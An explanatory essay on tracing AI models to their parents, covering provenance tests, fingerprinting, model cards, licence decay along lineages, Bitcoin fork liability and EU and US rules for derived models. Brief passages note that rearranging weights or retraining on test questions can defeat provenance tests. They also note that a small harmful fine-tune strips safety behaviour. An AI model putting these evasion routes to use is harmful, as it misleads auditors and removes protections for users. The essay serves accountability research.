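Nobody outside Cursor can compare Composer's weights with Kimi's. For such cases, researchers have developed tests that require only sending questions to the suspect model and comparing its answers with those of the possible parent.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested whether one model descended from another by comparing the first token, or word fragment, that each produced after thousands of random prompts. They counted how often the suspected descendant agreed with the possible parent and with a set of unrelated models, and classified it as a descendant only if it agreed with the parent significantly more often than with every unrelated model. In their tests, 90–95% of these classifications were correct, and the method found 80–90% of the descendants.

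Later studies of the same idea got very different results. When Li, Zeng and colleagues tested it on 160 true pairs and 2,400 false ones, its error rates imply that it found 146 of the true pairs and wrongly matched one false pair. But when Zhang and colleagues sent prompts to chat models in their makers' recommended chat format, the test was little better than guessing. It worked well again once they removed the format from every prompt. A company that sells access to a model usually adds this format itself, so outsiders can't remove it.

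Zhang and colleagues designed their own test, Stemma, to avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions:

1. They put 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge, to the suspected parent. They asked each question four times, moving the answer options around each time.
2. They kept the questions where the parent chose the same wrong answer at least three times out of four and an unrelated model chose it at most once. Good models often share right answers, whereas an unusual mistake is more likely to be inherited.
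3. They ranked these questions by how strongly the parent preferred its wrong answer and how rarely the unrelated model chose it, and kept the best 40.
4. They put the 40 questions to the suspect, again in four arrangements each.

The result is the share of the suspect's answers that match the parent's mistakes:

A = matching answers / 160

A model guessing at random would score about 0.25. In one example that counted each question once, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B shared 39 of its base model's 40 mistakes, while Qwen3-1.7B, which the same company trained separately, shared 10 of them.

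The researchers tested 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. Stemma found 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%) with the threshold set so that at most 1% of unrelated pairs exceeded it. It also worked well when they changed how the models ran, for example by adding instructions to act as a teacher or by making the answers more random.

The related pairs included fine-tunes, adapters, quantized copies, merges and distilled models, but Zhang and colleagues give no separate error rates for each type. The list of models implies that 14 pairs included a merged model and 12 included a distilled one. Stemma missed 12 pairs in all, so it could have missed every pair with a distilled model. The researchers also did not test heavy fine-tuning separately, although Nikolić and colleagues warn that their own method may fail after it.

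A 1% false-alarm rate is also too high for searching a whole hub. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 models descend from a flawed base. At the measured rates, Stemma would flag 878 of them, along with 990 models that do not descend from it, so more than half of the flagged models would be false alarms. The test is better suited to checking an existing suspicion, and Zhang and colleagues say that a score should not be the only basis for enforcement.

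### Detecting distillation

A student model may have none of its teacher's weights, so comparing weights can't identify the teacher. Stemma doesn't solve this problem. It was tested on distilled models that started from a known base and then trained on another model's answers, but only on whether it could identify the base, not the teacher. It could therefore link DeepSeek's small Qwen-based models to Qwen, but the test results don't show whether it could link them to R1.

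A developer can mark a model's outputs in advance to help detect other models trained on them. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes slightly altering the probabilities with which the original model, the teacher, chooses its words. A student model trained on the text picks up the same bias, and the developer can calculate how likely that bias would be in a student that had never seen the text. The method cannot help with models trained on older, unmarked text.

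Developers can also mark a model by training it to give a secret answer to a secret question. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tested two such methods on 48 derived models from six families. The secret answers appeared 52.1% and 58.3% of the time, while three methods that inspect the inside of the model identified the correct base model every time.

### A fuller model card

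Chae and colleagues propose recording descent in a standard safety card. To show why existing cards are inadequate, they examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026:

| Document | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

They also searched the cards for words related to risks. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones, but documentation differed clearly by developer, with more such words in cards from Meta and Google than in cards from Qwen. The word counts probably overstate how much the cards discuss safety, because the search counted any mention of "capabilities" under chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and of "availability" under information security. Both words are common in ordinary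 product descriptions.

The proposed safety card has a heritage section that lists the base model and its exact version, any merging method, and any further training. It also covers influences that leave no trace in the weights, such as training on another model's outputs, and the share of the training data that came from them. The cards for DeepSeek's small models would have to list both R1 and either Qwen or Llama, whatever label a program such as Ollama gave the models.

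A second section covers alignment provenance, meaning where the model's safety training came from. The maker states which kinds of training the model received, whether humans or another AI judged its answers, and, if an AI did, which one. This would help people trace a flaw that spread through training data rather than weights. The maker also lists a contact for safety concerns, which many derived models lack. According to the card, safety results apply only to the exact release, so the maker of a derived model should test it again instead of copying the parent's results.

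Developers would still fill in the card themselves, and Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers have an incentive to present their models favourably. They suggest outside audits, checks by the hub and badges for well-documented models. They leave cryptographic signing of cards to future work, and a signature would identify who made a claim but would not verify it. The template also excludes closed models that customers reach through an API, so it would not have applied to Composer 2.

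### When the maker does not cooperate

A maker may simply not mention the parent or may actively try to hide it, and these call for different markers:

| Marker | Whose help it needs | After ordinary fine-tuning | If the maker hides the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title, parent field or model card | The derived model's maker | Survives if the maker fills it in | Fails |
| Hash or signature of the parent's file | The parent's developer | Fails | Fails |
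| Planted secret answer | The parent's developer, before release | Worked a little over half the time | May survive, unless the maker trains it away |
| Comparison of weights | Nobody's, if the weights are public | Usually works | Rearranging the weights defeats three of modelDNA's four measures |
| Comparison of answers | Nobody's, if the suspect answers questions | Usually works | Retraining on the test questions could defeat it |

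Chain numbers have the same weakness as titles, because a fork's developers choose them. The parent hash in a block header is much stronger evidence of descent, because every node would reject a block without it. A model, by contrast, runs just as well without a declared parent.

Tests of a model's weights and answers work without the maker's cooperation, but they give probabilities rather than proof. Model hubs are in the best position to run them. At about two minutes per model, modelDNA could check the 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face in roughly 11 years on one computer, or about six weeks on a hundred. If one in a thousand results were a false accusation, the makers of about 2,900 models would have to respond to a false claim about their model's parent. A hub could limit the harm by asking the maker privately before publishing anything, and by showing the declared parent and the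 test result separately.

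## Who answers for a forked chain or a derived model

Anyone can look up a forked chain's ancestry, but that does not settle who has to repair the chain or pay for the harm it does. Tracing an AI model to its parent leaves the same question open. An English court came close to deciding it for Bitcoin's developers, but the claimant dropped the case before trial. Lawmakers have begun to write rules about who is responsible for AI models, but those rules leave out most of the people who publish derived versions.

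### Do developers owe anything to the owners of coins?

Tulip Trading is a Seychelles company associated with Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto. The company said it owned bitcoin worth about $4 billion at April 2021 prices, and that hackers had taken the encrypted files containing its private keys. Wright thought the coins might not have moved, because the hackers still had to break the encryption. Tulip sued the developers it alleged controlled four networks: Bitcoin, Bitcoin Cash, Bitcoin SV and the chain now called eCash (XEC). Each chain after the first had copied an earlier ledger, so the same coins were at the same addresses on all four. Tulip wanted each group of developers to write a patch that would move the coins to an address Tulip could control.

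Tulip's main argument was that developers are fiduciaries. In English law, a fiduciary, such as a trustee, has undertaken to act for another person in a relationship of trust and owes that person single-minded loyalty. In March 2022, Mrs Justice Falk in the High Court found that this argument had no realistic chance of success even if all of Tulip's factual claims were true. She did not think owners entrust their coins to a changing and unidentified group of programmers. The patch would also help only Tulip, and other users might object to anyone moving coins without a key.

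The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Tulip v Van der Laan* (2023). Lord Justice Birss reasoned that developers make decisions for everyone on a network, because only they can change the code in its main repository. They arguably must not use that power to add a feature that benefits them and makes owners' coins less safe. Birss thought such a duty could only be a fiduciary one, so changes in who the developers are cannot rule out every fiduciary duty. Developers also fix bugs, and nobody else can add a fix to the repository, so they arguably have a duty to fix bugs that people report to them.

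The last and hardest stage extends the duty from fixing bugs for everyone to recovering one owner's coins, once a court has decided who owns them. Birss accepted that this would develop the law significantly. But he pointed out that the developers would be updating code, as they already do, and that trustees often have to favour one beneficiary over another.

The Court of Appeal decided only that the claim deserved a trial. Much depended on how much control the developers had, which the parties disputed. The developers said they belonged to a large, shifting group of contributors, that miners would refuse to run the patch, and that a disagreement might create another chain. Tulip replied that miners had no way to refuse collectively, that a fork would happen only if some developers refused to make the change, and that the court's order would bind the developers who controlled the code.

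Past forks give each side some support. In 2016 Ethereum's developers did roughly what Tulip was asking for by releasing software that moved ether without the keyholder's signature, and about 85% of miners followed. But most of that community wanted the money returned. In May 2026 Dashjr released a version of Bitcoin Knots with the BIP-110 rules. Almost all miners ignored them, even when nodes running the software began to reject their blocks in August, which suggests that publishing code gives a developer little control when people do not want the change. Those miners could keep running Bitcoin Core, however. If Core's developers had all made the change under a court order, miners would have had to stay on an old version or find new developers to maintain it.

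The trial never took place. In a separate case, the High Court found that Wright was not Satoshi and, in a passage quoted by a reader on the news site LWN, that he had deliberately produced false documents. Tulip gave notice ending its case on 16 April 2024, according to Law360's *Craig Wright’s Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim* (2024). Freshfields' *Self proclaimed creator of bitcoin found to have lied by English court* describes the decision as voluntary. The 2023 ruling therefore helps a future claimant with better evidence get a trial, but it does not establish that developers owe owners anything.

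The same reasoning would matter if someone broke Bitcoin's signatures. An owner could argue that the developers knew about the flaw and had a duty to add safer signatures. Freezing old coins would be harder to defend, because it would shut out some owners to protect the others. Birss's remark about trustees suggests that this need not be disloyal, but no court has considered such a freeze.

### Refunds and dismissals after the August 2026 split

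The people who answered for BIP-110 answered to their customers and colleagues. The mining pool Ocean offered a separate connection for each side of the split, but it still sent some miners to the minority chain for about 18 hours without their knowledge. According to The Defiant, Ocean promised to pay them within 72 hours what they would have earned on the main chain, about 0.3 BTC in total.

That was roughly $19,500 at the August price. At the normal rate, Bitcoin's miners would have earned about 338 new bitcoins in 18 hours, so the refund implies that Ocean had misdirected around 0.09% of the hash rate. Peter Todd estimated the cost at $43,000 a day, or about 0.5 BTC over 18 hours. In the *BIP-110 Post Mortem*, Lopp wrote that Ocean refunded the miners, but his link appears to lead to the pool's original promise, not a record of payment.

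Ocean was unusually well placed to make a refund. It knew whose work it had misdirected and could measure how much each miner had done, and the main chain gave a clear value for that work. It also had a strong reason to pay, because miners can switch pools within minutes. Le (2026), in *BIP-110 Fork Stalls as OCEAN Fallout Deepens*, reports that the pool's hash rate fell by more than 96% amid the criticism, but does not show that the misdirected work caused the whole fall.

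Operators of the 3,125 nodes stuck on the minority chain were in a much weaker position. They had chosen to install the software and had paid nobody for it, and the loss from a few days without new blocks is hard to value.

Dashjr lost his position as an editor of Bitcoin's proposals. On 9 August Mark Erhardt, posting on GitHub as murchandamus (2026), in *process*, asked his fellow editors to remove him, on four grounds:

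- Dashjr had used his editorial powers in ways that raised concerns about a conflict of interest. He had tried to give BIP-110 a number on Twitter before the mailing list had discussed it, and had merged a change to the proposal within minutes of its submission.
- He had done little of the editors' work. Since April 2024 he had written fewer than 1% of their comments.
- By championing a contentious fork, he had left the community that develops Bitcoin.
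- Trust and communication between him and the other editors had broken down.

In *Re*, a reply on the developers' mailing list, Dashjr (2026) called the accusations false. He wrote that he had followed the process for years and that it was Erhardt who had stopped communicating and should go. After the editors removed Dashjr, he called the removal an abuse of power, according to Le.

The first two grounds concern how Dashjr did the job, while the third comes close to punishing him for his side in the dispute. Olaoluwa Osuntokun, another editor, tried to separate Dashjr's conduct from his side. He wrote that developers were free to fork, and that the question was whether the editors could trust someone who bypassed their process when it suited him. But he also argued that the leader of a competing coin had a conflict of interest, so Dashjr would probably have faced the same demand even if he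 had handled BIP-110 correctly.

The editors had no procedure for removing a fellow editor. The Defiant's *Bitcoin's BIP Editors Remove Luke Dashjr Two Days After BIP-110 Fork Stalled* reports that they removed him in about 26 hours by withdrawing his GitHub access and deleting one line from a list of names. Antoine Riard, a developer who supported the outcome, thought Dashjr should have been suspended temporarily and given at least two weeks to answer each charge. He also wanted the rules to require editors to stay neutral. Riard's objection is a good one, since the colleagues who decided the case had fallen out with Dashjr. The harm was limited, though, because an editor cannot change which blocks nodes accept, and Dashjr went on maintaining Bitcoin Knots.

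Dashjr and Ocean parted on 29 August. In a joint statement, they said that he had resigned as chairman, chief technology officer and director, and that the company had bought back all his shares (OCEAN, 2026). They attributed this to "different visions for the future of Bitcoin mining", and neither admitted fault.

### Licence terms that disappear along a lineage

Developers lose most of their control over a model's weights once they publish them, so some attach terms of use. A licence might forbid using the model for surveillance or malware and require anyone who passes it on to keep the same terms. This only helps if people who receive derived models can see the terms.

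Xu and colleagues studied use restrictions in their October 2025 snapshot of 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories. Their program looked for prohibitions near named harms and for known responsible-use licences. Checked against 200 licences labelled by a person and a language model, it missed about one restrictive licence in eleven and rarely flagged an unrestricted one. The researchers then took 1,916 original models with use restrictions and traced 133,812 of their descendants, up to ten steps away.

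They first measured retention, the share of descendants whose own licence evidence still shows a use restriction. It falls by half about every 1.31 steps, so after h steps the fitted share is

retention = 2^(−h/1.31)

At three steps, 3 divided by 1.31 is 2.29, and 2^(−2.29) is about 0.20. Only a fifth of great-grandchildren would still show any restriction.

The second measure is the auditable share, the proportion of descendants with enough public evidence to tell whether restrictions apply. A model is not auditable if it or an ancestor lacks usable licence information, or if it merges parents with conflicting terms that nobody has reconciled.

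| Steps from the original | Restriction still visible (fitted) | Auditable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 38% |
| 2 to 4 | 35% to 12% | At times above 50% |
| 6 | 4% | 26% |
| 7 | 2% | 9% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because retention can count the same model several times, once for each restricted ancestor, while the auditable share counts each model once. The auditable share also rises and falls before it collapses, so the smooth curve describes only the loss of visible restrictions.

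Xu and colleagues call seven steps the "governance horizon" because by then at least 80% of models lack enough evidence. The figure for the first step probably matters more, since most descendants are within a few steps of the original and 62% of direct children already lack enough evidence.

To see whether open sharing always has this effect, the researchers examined PyPI, the main index of Python software packages. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derived programs to keep the same terms, and scored the licences of packages that depend on them from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL). The average score fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through step five. Packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, which may explain why the decline levels off.

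This comparison is suggestive but loose, because one study measures whether a restriction is visible and the other measures how strict a licence is. Using a software package also differs from modifying a copy of it. In addition, the results look equally bad for both at the first step and differ only later.

Xu and colleagues then simulated rules that a hub could impose on models without licence information. In an inheritance rule, such a model takes the strictest terms among its ancestors. A mandatory declaration does the same, but if no ancestor has any terms, the hub treats the model as restricted by default. The table shows the average number of steps before the auditable share falls to 20%:

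| Share of unlabelled models the hub deals with | Inheritance rule | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Inheritance has almost no effect until the hub covers nearly every model, because many lineages have no terms to inherit. Mandatory declaration helps at lower coverage, but part of the gain comes from how the simulation defines "auditable", which includes models the hub labels restricted by default even if their makers never intended a restriction. The simulation therefore shows how to get an answer for every model, but not how to ensure that the answer is correct.

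Xu and colleagues point out that restrictions may remain legally binding even when nobody can see them, but a business three steps down a model's lineage can hardly follow terms it cannot find.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to, among other things, document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Someone who alters a model takes on a provider's duties if the change makes them a provider too.

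The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set out who is responsible for a derived model. If the original provider fine-tunes, quantizes, merges or distils its own model, the result is still the same model, and the provider's duties continue. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, someone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the modifier's duties then cover only the modification.

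A rule of thumb puts the number of operations in training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The threshold is a third of this, or 2.4 × 10²³. Someone else then fine-tunes the model on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 300 million tokens.

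| Later training by someone else | Tokens | Operations | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | None | Almost none | About 0% |
| Fine-tune on 100,000 examples | 300 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.002% |
| Long specialist training, for instance on code | 500 billion | 2.4 × 10²² | 3.3% |
| The threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 33.3% |

The fine-tune is nearly 17,000 times too small to make its maker a provider. If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original compute, the guidelines use fixed thresholds instead: a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes these as a fallback. The long code training run in the table falls below even the lower threshold of 3.3 × 10²².

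A few products do exceed the threshold. Cursor's vice president said that about a quarter of the compute behind its coding model Composer 2 went into Moonshot's base model. By that estimate, Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as the base model's training, or nine times the threshold.

Compute is a sensible indicator of new capabilities but a poor one of lost safeguards. In tests of the repair method TRACE, fine-tuning on 100 to 1,000 harmful examples made most answers to harmful requests unsafe. On the 8-billion-parameter model above, fine-tuning on a thousand such examples would use less than a millionth of the compute threshold. A case like this might still meet the underlying test, a significant change in systemic risk, but a regulator would have to prove the change without relying on the compute figure.

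The indicator also applies to each modifier separately. If five modifiers in a row each add 20% of the original amount of training, the final model will have received as much training after the original release as before it, but none of the five will have crossed the threshold.

Other duties depend on use, not compute. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that someone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its new provider, and that the original provider may have to help. A small company that turns a fine-tune into a recruitment tool could therefore have heavier duties than the person who made the fine-tune. Publishing a model as a private hobby may create no duties, since the Act covers models supplied in the course of a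 commercial activity, even if they are free.

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, became applicable on 27 July 2026 and aims to simplify the Act and reduce its overlap with other laws. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. The one-third figure comes from the guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission can revise it without new legislation. The Commission's AI Office has since published questions and answers explaining how duties shift when someone fine-tunes a model, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

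### How California and New York count later training

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it would exceed the threshold. A developer must also publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version.

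SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, computing power above the law's threshold. A person who downloads a model trained above that threshold and fine-tunes it does not become responsible for the original training run. The law therefore prevents a large company from splitting its training into parts to stay below the limit, but does little about versions that other people derive from a model.

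The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took more account of derived models. Besides very large models, it covered a model distilled from one of them if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. Its duties applied only to developers who had spent more than $100 million on training such models, so a small company that distilled somebody else's model would have had no duties. The governor signed the act in December 2025, after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, with duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hardly anyone who publishes a fine-tune on Hugging Face comes close to the thresholds in either state.

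### Who should have the duty

The case for holding the original developer responsible is that it knows most about the model, can fix a flaw in every future copy before publishing the weights, and usually has the most money. The main objection is that its control ends at release. The Commission expects providers of models with systemic risk to keep reducing the risk throughout the model's life, but a developer that has published its weights can add new safeguards only to versions it releases later. If it were liable for whatever strangers did with the old versions, it would have a strong reason to stop publishing weights. The developer could instead answer for flaws it could have found before release and for telling people about those it found later, but not for someone else's decision to remove a safeguard. This narrower duty would avoid most of the problem.

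The case for holding modifiers responsible is strong when they remove safeguards on purpose or sell a specialised model without testing it, because they caused the change and are often the only people who know what went into it. The case is weaker for most people on a model hub, who are often anonymous and lose interest within weeks. Harmless training can also weaken a model's refusals without the modifier noticing. Mrs Justice Falk faced a similar difficulty with Bitcoin's developers, and did not think anyone could realistically argue that they had to stay in the role and keep providing updates. It could still be reasonable to require modifiers to state the parent model and the kind of training, which takes a few minutes, and to repeat the safety tests before selling the model.

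Model hubs do not make the models they host, but they can reach far more users than any single maker can. A hub can require uploaders to state a file's licence and parent model, and can put a warning on every declared descendant of a flawed model. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, only rules of this kind kept licence terms visible in deep lineages. The objection to holding hubs responsible for every harmful model is that they would have to judge millions of files by unreliable tests. They would probably delete doubtful files, and users could then move to a site with fewer rules. Bitcoin's proposal editors faced a smaller version of this problem when Greg Maxwell worried that a careful procedure would make people think the editors had authority over Bitcoin. A hub does have authority over its own site, so it makes sense to hold it responsible for keeping accurate records and acting on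 reports, but not for what each model does.

The deployer, the business that offers the model to users, chooses the version and makes money from it. Someone harmed by a recruitment tool can usually name the company that used it, but hardly ever the maker of a fine-tune three steps up the lineage. Ocean could promise a refund quickly because, like many companies that run a model for others, it could identify its customers and calculate the loss.

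Deployers will reply that they often cannot tell what they are buying. Cursor did not at first tell customers that Composer 2 came from Kimi, and a small firm cannot test a model the way its developer can. This lack of information is a reason to let a deployer recover its losses from a supplier that hid or misdescribed the model's origin, but a weaker reason to excuse the deployer altogether, because the injured person knew even less and had no say in choosing the model.

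The deployer is the best party to answer first for harm caused by a commercial product. This doesn't work when someone runs an altered model on a private machine to hurt another person, because the user is then the deployer and may have no money or never be found. Perplexity and Nous Research altered their models under their own names, but someone who wants a model for crime has good reason to stay anonymous. Only the original developer had a chance to make that harm less likely before anyone downloaded the weights, which is the best reason for it to keep some responsibility for what it releases.
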